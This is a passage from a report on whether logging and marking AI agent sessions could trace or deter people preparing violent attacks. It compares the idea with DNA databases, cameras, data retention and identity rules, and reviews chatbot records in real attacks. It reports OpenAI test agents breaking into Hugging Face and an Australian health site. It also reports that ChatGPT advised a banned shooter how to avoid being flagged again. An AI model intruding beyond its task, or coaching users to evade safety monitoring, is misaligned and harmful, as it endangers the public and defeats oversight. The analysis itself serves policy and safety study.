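| Web pages, 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Cyber sessions, 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |

Even 200 innocent candidates are far too many for the police to treat as suspects. The provider's staff could read the 200 sessions and discard the irrelevant ones, but they would be reading the private conversations of people who have done nothing suspicious. The web figures may also be too favourable, because the tests counted false matches for single pages. A real browsing session can include dozens of pages, and each adds traits that might match.

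If the agent returns, the police can plant a new random set of traits and look for accounts that match both times. Chocron and colleagues didn't test this, but arithmetic suggests it would help a lot. If chance matches are independent, searching twice at the conversation setting with a 1.5% false-match rate leaves about 23 innocent candidates and finds the right account 93% of the time. Searching twice at the 0.20% setting leaves fewer than one innocent candidate on average, but finds the right account only 62% of the time. In practice, chance matches wouldn't be fully independent, because a person whose conversations naturally show many of the listed traits could match repeatedly.

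A unique code produces almost no false candidates, because a long random string will almost never appear in another session by accident. It would make sense for the police to search for a code first and turn to traits only if that search finds nothing. Most false candidates would then arise in searches for people who hide.

### From test data to a provider's logs

The experiments didn't use real logs from any AI provider. The conversations were synthetic and dealt with everyday assistance, so the false-match rate may be different for the much more varied messages that people send to a real service. The web pages were real, but the marked pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with texts of equal length, and they acknowledge that the extra text may have helped the software find the traits.

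They also chose the detection threshold for the cyber tests after seeing how different thresholds performed, which tends to make results look better than they are. They disclose this and publish the results for the other thresholds too.

Speed matters if a provider has to search its logs while someone is still preparing an attack. Chocron and colleagues timed the search for codes in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 web documents and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of documents, so dividing a larger log among many machines should keep the search fast. Searching for traits takes more computing. One version uses the model's internal data, which a provider would store only briefly, so the request would have to arrive soon after the agent had read the marker.

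The method relies on an honest provider that keeps a log and connects each session to an account. It doesn't cover self-hosted models, and it identifies only the account, not the person using it.

None of the experiments involved a person deciding whether to use an agent. The "users" that resisted tracing were programs Chocron and colleagues had instructed to do so. The results therefore help estimate the risk an attacker would face, but they don't show whether he would know of that risk or change his plans because of it.

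### Finding the right agent in a group

A session may also be only part of a job that several agents share. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) tested whether an investigator could work out which agent in such a group had caused a problem. It compared ordinary records from the agents' communication protocols with records that link each step to the next, from the original plan to the final consequence.

The test used an F1 score, which is high only if the investigator finds most of the responsible agents and blames few others. The average score across 15 combinations of protocol and risk was 29.7% with the ordinary records and 95.5% with linked records. In some combinations the score with ordinary records was zero, because they showed what the agents had exchanged but not which exchange had led to the harm.

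This supports the earlier argument that a second agent's log entries should contain the code of the agent that started it. The test identifies an agent within a system, so an investigator would still need to identify the account and the person behind it.

### Two traces outside the laboratory

Two incidents in 2026, neither involving violence, give a rough idea of how tracing works in practice. In both, the agents belonged to OpenAI and were doing internal work, so there was no customer to identify and no one using an account to hide their identity. That should have made the agents easier to trace than a user's agent.

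In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that they took 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face noticed the attack and had an excellent record of it, with more than 17,000 logged events. But according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the company could describe the attacker only as "an autonomous agent framework" when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

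OpenAI didn't realise that it had the other half of the evidence when it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on 16 July. In both accounts, an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate strange activity in its own research systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

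Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had stolen them. It had also found an OpenAI server's name and an account with another company that OpenAI had identified as the agents' storage area. These details served as markers, although nobody had planted them. The two companies identified the source of the attack a week after it ended, when their staff compared what they had found.

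Signing the agents' web requests would probably not have shortened that week, because the agents reached Hugging Face partly through other companies' services and used other people's credentials. Searching OpenAI's logs for one of the stolen credentials might have worked, but Hugging Face would first have had to suspect OpenAI or ask every provider to run the same search.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the company's research network, and staff connected it to the same kind of cyber test. They decided they didn't need to stop the test. The intrusion at Hugging Face came two weeks later.

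The second incident is the OpenAI agent's break-in, mentioned earlier, at an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that government systems failed to detect the access and that the Australian investigation would look at why. Any trace therefore had to start with OpenAI's logs.

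Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent entered the site on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the government agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the event. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

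The first 54 of those days matter most for tracing a violent plan, because OpenAI held the record during that time but hadn't found the incident in it. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI would normally have erased a consumer's deleted ChatGPT conversation after 30 days. A record left by a customer's agent could therefore have disappeared before anyone thought to look for it.

The warning was delayed further because OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tips from the public, where the agency's security staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. If a customer's agent had spent that June morning preparing an attack for July, the log could have helped detectives afterwards, but the warning would have come too late to stop the attack.

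## What other kinds of traceability did to crime

No one in the tests of agent tracing was deciding whether to commit a crime, so the closest evidence on deterrence comes from older measures that made people easier to identify. Governments have put cameras in public places, stored offenders' DNA and ordered telephone companies to keep connection records. Some have made people prove who they are before they post a comment or buy a SIM card, and the European Union makes sellers check who is buying certain ingredients of explosives. The best evaluations concern DNA databases, which work differently from an agent log. The explosives rules resemble an agent log much more closely, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they deter anyone.

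### Cameras in public places

Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, combined 40 years of research on security cameras. The typical study counts crimes in an area before and after the cameras go up, and does the same in a similar area without cameras. Let $a$ and $b$ be the counts before and after in the area with cameras, and $c$ and $d$ the counts before and after in the other area. The odds ratio is

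$$\text{OR} = \frac{a \times d}{b \times c},$$

and a value above 1 favours the cameras. Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 80 with cameras and from 100 to 95 without them. The ratio is then about 1.19, and the area with cameras has about 16% less crime than the comparison would predict.

Across all the studies, crime fell by about 13% relative to the comparison areas. It fell by about 37% in car parks and 12% in residential areas. Property crime and vehicle crime each fell by about 14%, but the review found no significant effect on violent crime.

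A thief who sees a camera can leave the car alone and come back another night, while somebody in a fight outside a bar probably isn't thinking about cameras. That would explain the difference, but it also means that most of the violence in these studies has little in common with a planned attack. So the result doesn't show whether cameras deter people who prepare for weeks. Crime Prevention Victoria, an Australian state government service, says in its summary of the review that researchers still need to learn more about cameras in public transport, which terrorists have often attacked.

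The evidence also has weaknesses. Authorities tend to install cameras where crime is unusually high, and crime in such places may fall without them. 3ie, an organisation that assesses research on public policy, has low confidence in the review by Piza and colleagues.

According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, cameras worked better when somebody actively monitored them and when the authorities combined them with other measures. The finding about monitoring is useful for agents because a log that a provider stores but never searches is like a camera that nobody watches.

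### DNA databases in America and Denmark

A DNA database lets police link a crime to someone they would not otherwise have suspected. Comparing offenders in the database with offenders outside it would be misleading, because governments usually register the most serious offenders first. Two studies avoided this problem by using changes in the law.

Doleac (2017), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, studied men released from prison in seven American states. She compared those released in the year before their state extended its database to their kind of offence with those released in the year after. The two groups were very similar, but the later one was much more likely to have to give a DNA sample. For serious violent offenders, the new laws raised that chance by 42 percentage points and lowered the share with a new conviction within five years by 1.9 points. The effect of the requirement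 itself is therefore

$$\frac{-0.0192}{0.4248} \approx -0.045,$$

or 4.5 percentage points. About 27% of the men released before the change had a new conviction within five years, so this is a fall of 17%. For serious property offenders the fall was 6%, and it shrank to a statistically unclear 3% when Doleac took account of the month of release and the men's backgrounds.

The labels in these results refer to the men's earlier crimes, so the results don't necessarily reverse the pattern for cameras. The 17% is a fall in new convictions of any kind among men whose earlier crimes were violent, and part of it may reflect fewer thefts. Doleac found no clear effect on men with a murder conviction, but there were fewer than 5,000 of them and the estimate is very uncertain.

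Convictions are an awkward measure of deterrence because a DNA database also helps police to solve crimes:

$$P(\text{new conviction}) = P(\text{new crime}) \times P(\text{conviction} \mid \text{new crime}).$$

The database may deter people from committing crimes, but it may also increase the share of crimes that lead to conviction, so a fall in convictions understates deterrence. An earlier version of the study, Doleac (2012), found that violent offenders in the database were more likely to return to prison, and concluded that better detection outweighed deterrence. The reversal between versions is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the exact American figures.

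*The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (Anker, Doleac and Landersø, 2021) uses better data. In May 2005, Denmark allowed police to add anyone charged with an offence carrying a maximum sentence of at least 18 months to its DNA database. By October, the share of charged offenders in the database had risen from 4% to almost 40%. The study covers 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, from two years before the change to two years after. It leaves out the summer of 2005, when police departments were short of staff and had not fully introduced the new rules.

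The table shows how registration changed the chance of a new conviction. The percentages in the last column follow from the other two.

| Time since the charge | New conviction before the reform | Change due to registration | Relative fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 15.3% | −6.5 points | 42% |
| 2 years | 29.8% | −7.5 points | 25% |
| 3 years | 37.5% | −4.7 points | 13% |

Most people quote the 42% figure, but it applies only to the first year. By the third year the effect was much smaller in relative terms and only marginally significant. Some of that drop in the effect may be artificial, because men outside the database could enter it when police charged them again, which made the two groups more alike.

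In the first year, convictions for violent crime fell by 63% and convictions for property crime by 34%. Weapons convictions fell by 91%. These are especially relevant here because they include illegal possession of firearms and explosives, and getting a weapon can be a preparatory step. However, the share of men with a weapons conviction fell from about 1.1% to almost none, the drop was only marginally significant, and the study doesn't separate explosives from other weapons.

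### Separating deterrence from detection and prison

Anker and colleagues used the delay in DNA testing to separate deterrence from detection. Danish police could expect to wait up to four weeks for a DNA result, so a database match was very unlikely to have led them to anyone they charged within three weeks of a crime. Any fall in convictions from these early charges should therefore come from deterrence.

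Convictions after fast charges fell by 43% in the first year. Convictions after slower charges hardly changed, which makes sense if registration prevented some crimes and helped police solve others.

Earlier imprisonment can't explain the falls in the table. A database can reduce crime without deterring anyone if police catch a man after one burglary instead of five, because he commits fewer crimes while in prison. But the falls are in the chance of having at least one new conviction, and a man whom a DNA match sends to prison already has one, so his case makes the measured fall smaller. Anker and colleagues also checked whether registration led to convictions for older crimes and found no such effect. When they adjusted the number of convictions for the time each man had spent in prison, the estimated effect became slightly larger.

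On the question of prison, Doleac found that states with growing databases had less crime but no significant change in arrest rates, which she took as evidence of deterrence. This is weaker evidence than the Danish comparison, because arrest rates also depend on which crimes disappear. If people gave up the crimes that were easiest for police to solve, the arrest rate could stay level even though police were using the database to catch more offenders.

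The Danish data also made it possible to estimate how strongly crime responds to the chance of detection. Let $\bar p$ be the share of crimes that police solved without the database, $\Delta$ the change in crimes per registered man over three years, and $\delta$ the number of additional crimes per man that police detected because of registration. The elasticity is

$$\varepsilon = \bar p \, \frac{\Delta}{\delta} = 0.399 \times \frac{-0.523}{0.077} \approx -2.7.$$

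A 1% rise in the chance of detection, such as from 40% to 40.4%, therefore reduced crime by about 2.7%. Registration raised the chance that police identified the offender by only three to four percentage points. Hjalmarsson's study of young Americans, described earlier, found no convincing effect from a larger rise in the perceived risk of jail, so small changes evidently matter in some settings but not others.

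The Danish elasticity doesn't apply to the invented chain of four links, because most users would never notice the change in the chance of a trace. Perfect identification of the provider raised that chance by 11% in relative terms, so the elasticity would predict an implausible 30% fall in preparation through agents.

The Danes knew they were being registered because a police officer took a sample of their saliva, which is a much clearer warning than a paragraph in a provider's terms. They had all already been charged with a crime, and Anker and colleagues caution that their results don't extend to the whole population. In the study, registration cut new convictions by 71% among men charged for the first time and by 30% among the others. An agent's provider would be warning millions of people, very few of whom have any violent plans.

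DNA is also harder to avoid leaving than a log. Anker and colleagues note that people constantly shed skin cells and that removing them from a crime scene takes extensive effort and planning. DNA has two other advantages over an agent's log. A profile in the database leads straight to a named person, and victims usually report a burglary or an assault.

Even a permanent link to a named person does not always deter crime. Doleac cites three studies in which American sex offender registries failed to reduce reoffending among the people on them. She suggests that public registration may make it harder for former prisoners to return to ordinary life. A confidential log would not have that effect, but the studies show that making known offenders easier to watch is not enough by itself to reduce reoffending.

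### Germany without retained connection data

Connection records are more like an agent's action log than DNA is, because private companies keep them and police request them later. From 2008, German law required telephone and internet companies to store records of who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law on 2 March 2010. Police could still request any records the companies kept for their own purposes, such as billing.

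*Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung?* (Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues, 2011), a study by the Max Planck Institute for criminal law, investigated whether the end of data retention had left gaps in protection. The researchers examined the share of recorded crimes that police solved between 1987 and 2010 and interviewed investigators, prosecutors and judges. They also compared Germany with Switzerland, which had required retention for about ten years, and Austria, which had not yet introduced it.

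Researchers found no change in German clear-up rates that they could attribute to data retention or its end. This held for murder and for computer crime, where investigators said they needed the data most. The researchers also compared Germany with Switzerland and found no sign that retention had helped Swiss police solve more crimes.

However, the test could have detected only a drastic fall in clear-up rates, according to *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Albrecht, 2012), a summary for the German parliament, which also explains that a controlled experiment was impossible. Police recorded so many crimes that the cases involving connection data hardly affected the totals. Retention could therefore have been decisive in a few dozen serious investigations without noticeably changing the national rates.

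The study also measured whether police solved crimes, which bears only indirectly on whether people were deterred from committing them. If retention did not noticeably raise the chance of getting caught, a well-informed offender had little reason to fear it.

On terrorism, Albrecht and colleagues found no indication that retained data had prevented an attack in recent years, though it may have helped investigations afterwards. They also asked why nobody had used digital traces that the authorities already had. An agent log would have the same weakness, since it too could go unused.

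Investigators, by contrast, described at least two cases in which police failed to avert a concrete danger to someone's life because companies refused to provide location or other data. They said police also could not identify who had made several online threats of shooting rampages and other violence. One investigator compared the internet to road traffic without number plates.

These accounts deserve some weight because such cases would not show up in national statistics, but the accounts are hard to verify. The federal police had published a list of investigations that supposedly suffered from the lack of data. Albrecht checked the five killings in Germany on the list and found that three had led to convictions for murder or manslaughter in less than a year.

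In 2012, *Der Spiegel* reported on alleged political influence over the study and called it a report made to order in the headline. The institute rejected that impression as false in a press release, *Empirische Studie des Max-Planck-Instituts für ausländisches und internationales Strafrecht* (2012).

Later debates did not produce a better test. When the government proposed a new retention law, the German Bar Association (DAV) objected that there were still no reliable findings on whether blanket retention could achieve its aims. Bug (2016), in *Terrorismusbekämpfung als Waffe gegen Alltagskriminalität* ("Counter-terrorism as a weapon against everyday crime"), examined the gap between the arguments for retention and how it worked in practice.

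After the court's decision, each company kept data for a different length of time. In the German interviews, some experts suspected that technically skilled offenders were taking advantage of this, although the study did not measure how often it happened. A person who wants an agent that leaves few records could likewise look for a provider that keeps few.

### Real names and registered SIM cards

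South Korea's real-name rule resembles an identity check on the person behind an agent's account. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post a comment. The threshold later fell to 100,000. The government wanted to reduce libel, false rumours and abuse, particularly after several celebrities killed themselves.

The measured effect on abuse was small. Poynter (2012) relays a report that the Korean Communications Commission found malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* treated the start of the law as a natural experiment and found less abusive language overall, so the official figure may understate the effect. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*, a study of the Daum portal, found that the total number of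 comments clearly fell in the short term. The law may therefore have discouraged many harmless comments along with a small number of abusive ones.

The rule was easy to avoid. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that people who wanted to post abuse used foreign news sites, which the law did not cover. This is a brief claim from a small outlet, but researchers were also studying this behaviour at the time. Han and Kim's *인터넷실명제와 우회로의 선택* (2011) examined whether Koreans who took part in online discussion censored themselves or intended to find a way around the system.

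The Constitutional Court unanimously ended the rule in August 2012. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that the judges thought the rule discouraged dissent by making people fear punishment. In 2021 the court also struck down a separate identity rule for election periods.

An abusive comment takes seconds to write, and the writer may regret it an hour later, whereas a planned attack takes longer to prepare. Even if identification has only a small effect on impulsive commenters with little at stake, it might have more effect on someone planning an attack, who has time to consider the risk of prison. However, that person also has more time to find a foreign website that doesn't require identification.

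Many countries require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card, often to prevent terrorism and telephone extortion. The evidence that this reduces crime is poor. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, has argued that no empirical research shows a direct reduction, though its members pay for the checks and so are not neutral. Mexico ordered mobile users to register in 2009 and abandoned the scheme within about three years, after it failed to curb telephone extortion.

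The police officers Albrecht and colleagues interviewed still wanted stronger checks on SIM cards, especially prepaid ones. They complained about online accounts in the name of Donald Duck. Stronger checks would help at the fourth link, but they do little if the buyer gets a card through someone else.

### Buying the ingredients of explosives

Controls on explosives precursors, the chemicals used to make explosives, address the problem most similar to that of an agent's errand, because buying these chemicals, like placing the order in the invented shop, is usually legal and innocent. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, requires sellers both to identify buyers and to watch for suspicious behaviour.

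The regulation bars members of the public from buying certain substances above set concentrations, although a country may issue licences for some of them. Sellers must check the licence and the buyer's identity. They must ask business customers about their trade and how they intend to use the product, and keep this information for 18 months. For a wider group of substances, sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours. One ground for suspicion is that a customer can't plausibly explain what the product is for.

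Under these duties, the seller looks for warning signs during the sale, and a report can arrive while the attack is still in preparation. In the invented case, the warning came only after two weeks.

Two cases from before the regulation show how much depends on somebody acting on a warning. In 2011, an American chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from a student in Texas. Agents arrested him before he could build a bomb, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison. In Norway, customs officers passed Anders Breivik's name to the security service in December 2010 because he had made a small purchase of chemicals from abroad. The service did not follow it up in time, and he killed 77 people the following July. He had also set up a farming business, which gave him an apparently legitimate reason to buy fertiliser.

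Leaving their names in the sellers' records deterred neither man. The control still led to an interception in Texas, but in Norway nobody looked into the buyer quickly enough for the record to help.

The European Commission reviewed the regulation's 2013 predecessor and concluded that the rules had helped to reduce the threat but needed strengthening. The Commission relied largely on information from governments and businesses about how the system was working. Such information can show that fewer dangerous products are on sale or that shops send more reports, but not how many people gave up a plan because they would have had to identify themselves. The 2019 regulation also requires an evaluation by February 2026.

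Any evaluation faces the problem that bomb attacks are rare. Suppose a country normally has three a year and a new control reduces the expected number to two. If attacks happen independently of one another, the chance of still seeing three or more in the next year is

$$1 - e^{-2}\left(1 + 2 + \frac{2^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.32.$$

So even if a control prevented a third of all attacks, the annual number of attacks would not fall in about one year out of three. Denmark could measure the effect of its DNA reform because thousands of young men committed new crimes every year.

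American states restricted sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine, and federal law later required buyers to show identification and sign a logbook. The economists Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated in 2014 that the state restrictions had reduced the number of illegal laboratories by 36%, but found no clear sign that people consumed less of the drug. Small producers evidently found it harder to work, but larger suppliers could replace them.

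Someone planning an attack usually has no supplier waiting to take over, so displacement might be less complete. But the restrictions also limited how much people could buy and where, so their effect was not due to identification alone. The same is true of the European rules.

### Which results apply to agents

The table compares the five kinds of measure. The last column gives the main difference from an agent log.

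| Measure | Measured effect | Evidence on violence | Displacement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 13% less crime | No significant effect | Studies look mainly at nearby areas | People can see them |
| DNA databases | New convictions down 42% after one year in Denmark, 17% over five years for violent offenders in America | Violent convictions down 63% after one year in Denmark | Hard to avoid leaving DNA | Covers known offenders |
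| Connection data | No visible change in crimes solved | No sign of prevented terrorist attacks | Suspected, not measured | Measures investigation |
| Real names and SIM cards | 0.9% fewer malicious comments | Little useful evidence | Foreign websites, other people's cards | Mostly minor or impulsive acts |
| Precursor controls | More oversight, deterrence unknown | Individual interceptions | Other pretexts and suppliers | Seller checks the purchase itself |

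Only the DNA studies find a clear reduction in violence, and those studies cover people the police already knew. None of the evaluations looks at planned attacks separately. The results for property crime are more consistent, though precursor controls and real-name rules have little to do with property crime.

The best evidence that agent logs would deter violence comes from Denmark. Registration there raised the chance of identification by only a few percentage points, without longer sentences or more police on the street. Yet young men with a recent criminal charge, many of them for violence, committed markedly fewer crimes. If people with that history respond to a modest risk, an ambivalent person might well respond to a warning that his agent keeps a record under his name. He may also not look for another tool, since the lone attackers described earlier were mostly careless about security.

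The Korean experience is the best counterargument. People always carry their DNA, but a Korean commenter could avoid identification by opening a foreign website, and an agent's user can avoid it by opening an ordinary browser. Bad behaviour fell very little in Korea, where avoiding identification took almost no effort. The DNA results also come from people who wanted to stay out of prison, unlike the many mass attackers who don't expect to survive.

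The argument from Korea seems stronger for ordinary errands, which take minutes without an agent, and it would be unreasonable to expect a log to have anything like the Danish effect on them. The Danish evidence is more relevant where the user can't easily do without the agent and the provider makes the log as hard to overlook as giving a saliva sample.

The precursor rules suggest that attaching the check to the purchase could reduce displacement. A seller of a controlled chemical has to identify the customer whether a person or an agent fills in the order form. Agents could still make it harder for sellers to judge customers, because a seller who relies partly on a customer's explanation learns less when an agent writes it. It would then help to know that the customer is an agent and which provider holds the user's instructions.

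## Violent cases in which chatbot records existed

None of those evaluations involved AI. Since January 2025, several people have talked to a chatbot in the weeks or months before an attack, and chatbot providers have passed other users' typed threats to the police. The cases below all involve chatbots, and public accounts of them don't describe an agent buying, booking or sending anything for an attacker, so they offer no direct evidence on preparatory actions by agents.

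These cases are still relevant to action logs, because providers store conversations in the same kind of account as an agent's actions. The conversations are also riskier for the user, since writing about killing people gives the provider a reason to look at his account and an order for five ordinary items doesn't. Someone who isn't deterred by a record of such conversations probably won't be deterred by a record of his purchases.

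### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself.

OpenAI had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier. According to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but didn't tell the police, because it hadn't identified "credible and imminent planning".

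*Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort's law journal article about the case, says that about a dozen employees looked at the posts. It adds that Canadian law allowed OpenAI to report an emergency but didn't require it to, and that the same is true under American law.

In terms of the four links, OpenAI had noticed the danger and knew which account it came from, but the trace stopped there because OpenAI chose not to pass the information on.

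Who decided not to tell the police is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that students, teachers and a principal filed against OpenAI in September 2026. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI disputes the claims, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, denies that the head of the public relations team was involved in the decision or that public relations played any part in it.

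If the plaintiffs are right, a better threshold would have made little difference, because the people trained to apply the existing one had already recommended a report. If OpenAI is right, the threshold was the problem. A test of imminence will exclude nearly anyone whose attack is eight months away, even though police have the most time to stop those attacks.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the account under its newer, more flexible criteria. But looser criteria also cover many more people who will never hurt anyone. paNOW's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) quotes Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, who thinks police should hear about serious concerns even when a threat isn't imminent. She also warns that police lack the capacity to deal with every suspicion.

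A referral from OpenAI in June might have led local police to act, or it might have made no difference. They already knew about other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar, according to Mother Jones, an American magazine that has investigated several of these cases.

### The second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through another account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack, once her name was public. O'Leary acknowledges that the company already had a system for catching banned users who return, and that the system failed to detect her.

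A stronger link between accounts and people might have helped here. If OpenAI had verified its users' identities, it could have banned the person in June 2025 instead of only closing an account, or at least recognised her when she came back. That would have given it another chance to intercept her. It might not have deterred her, though, and the second account is the most informative record about deterrence in any of these cases.

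Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on the shooter's chat history and several people who knew about it. According to the magazine, she switched to a second account soon after losing her first, asked ChatGPT how to avoid getting flagged again, and followed its advice. She kept discussing violence with it until the month of the attack.

OpenAI has confirmed that the account existed but didn't respond to the magazine's questions about its contents. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) cautions that the magazine's first article on the conversations, in September, did not disclose its sources. A court may examine the chats, since British Columbia has sued OpenAI too. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that the province's departing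 attorney general has urged the incoming government to continue the case.

If Mother Jones is right, Van Rootselaar had a better reason than most users to believe that OpenAI was watching, because she had already lost an account over her conversations. She didn't give up her plans and kept using OpenAI's chatbot, but she changed how she wrote to it.

Van Rootselaar evidently cared about detection, though not enough to stop. This fits the earlier distinction between being stopped before an attack and being identified after it. She probably had little fear of being identified afterward, since she killed herself at the school and prosecutors quote messages in which she joked with an alleged accomplice about becoming infamous online. But another flag could have interfered with her plans.

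A ban is a fairly weak test of deterrence, however. As far as the public record shows, the police did not visit her about the June conversations, and being detected meant only that she had to open a new account. Someone who gets a visit from the police may react very differently. The ban may also have made matters worse by making her more careful without giving her much to fear.

Discord, an online chat service, had another set of records. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Bellingham, Washington, for conspiracy to commit murder. Prosecutors allege that this person gave Van Rootselaar advice and money in the six months before the attack, and that the two exchanged private messages every day. A grand jury has indicted the suspect, who has pleaded not guilty.

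If the allegations are true, leaving six months of written messages didn't deter the accomplice either. Unlike Van Rootselaar, this person was hundreds of miles from the school and could expect to survive, so the risk of being identified should have mattered more. Nobody used the messages to prevent the shooting, but they are now evidence against someone a court can still punish.

### Three attacks in 2025

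Three earlier attackers or suspects also left chatbot records, and no provider appears to have warned the police beforehand in any of those cases.

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla truck shortly before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The blast injured seven people. Las Vegas police announced about a week later that he had used ChatGPT while preparing, and his queries became evidence. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him already public information and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

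Livelsberger also rented the vehicle himself, a preparatory step that an agent could now take for a user. He rented it in his own name, and police found identity documents in the wreckage. Police would have learned nothing from a signed agent identity that they couldn't learn from the rental company. He made little effort to hide who he was, and he had little reason to because he intended to die.

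In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The man charged with the shooting survived, and a local television station, WCTV, obtained his ChatGPT conversations from a state prosecutor's office. Mother Jones later analysed about a year of them and reported that they contained suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens to school shooters in court. His last question to ChatGPT came about three minutes before the first shots.

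Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified an account associated with the suspect shortly after the attack and gave information to the police without being asked. An alert about his final question would have left officers three minutes to find him. An alert about his earlier conversations would have given them much more time, but the meaning of those conversations is much clearer to a reader who already knows about the shooting.

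The questions about court cases are unusual evidence that someone considered the consequences, much as people do in deterrence theory. If prosecutors have charged the right man, he attacked anyway. It is unclear from the conversations whether he knew that OpenAI kept what he wrote, or whether he would have cared.

A month later, a 16-year-old boy in Finland stabbed three girls at his school, all of whom survived. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, writes that the boy planned the attack after an extensive conversation with ChatGPT and reportedly used it to develop a manifesto. Her article argues for regulation and describes the case only briefly, so it is weak evidence of what he knew about the chat record. But people normally write manifestos for others to read, which suggests that he wasn't trying to stay anonymous.

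After these attacks, the authorities soon knew whom to investigate and could look for accounts in that person's name. Better agent identity would have added hardly anything to these investigations, though it helps when the police have only an order to work from, as in the invented shop case. The missed opportunities came before the attacks, when nobody noticed the conversations or, at Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI noticed them and didn't tell the police.

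### Threats that reached the police

Other chatbot records did reach the police before anyone was hurt. On 26 September 2026, a woman in Lee County, Florida, told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. She allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day, according to the arrest report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*.

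Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* reports that Anthropic's safety system flagged the message and that a human reviewer judged the threat credible and told law enforcement. Sheriff's deputies identified the user, went to her home and detained her without incident. Court records show a felony charge dated 30 September, four days after the threat.

She said she was using Claude as a diary. People write things in a diary because they don't expect anyone to read them, so the record was unlikely to deter her.

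She is charged under a Florida law that makes it a felony to send a written threat of a mass shooting in a way that lets another person view it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that she was preparing an attack, so a conviction would not establish whether Anthropic's report prevented one.

On 24 November 2026, a man in his forties in Namyangju, near Seoul, threatened in a conversation with Claude to blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic sent his messages and personal information to the FBI, which asked South Korea's national police for help. Korean investigators used the network address behind the conversation and other details to find his home.

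Officers arrived at about 11 a.m. on 2 December. According to local reports, a police tactical unit was also at the scene. They found no explosives, and the man said that Claude's answers had made him angry and that he had been swearing at it as a joke. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* reports that police closed the case. IBTimes UK reports that, on the day of the visit, police were still considering whether they could charge him.

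The trace led from a sentence typed into a chatbot to the correct home in another country. It took eight days, and since Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI immediately, most of that time must have passed after the company's report. Eight days might be enough to stop someone who is still gathering materials, but it would be far too slow for an attack planned for the same week. The man also doesn't seem to have hidden his internet connection, and he would have been harder to find if he had.

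Tom’s Hardware describes three more cases, which appear in the table with the two above. All the dates are in 2026.

| Place and alleged target | Chatbot company | Date of message | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, a former girlfriend | OpenAI | March | Guilty plea in August, eight years' probation |
| San Antonio, an elementary school | Anthropic | 11 August | Arrest on a felony charge |
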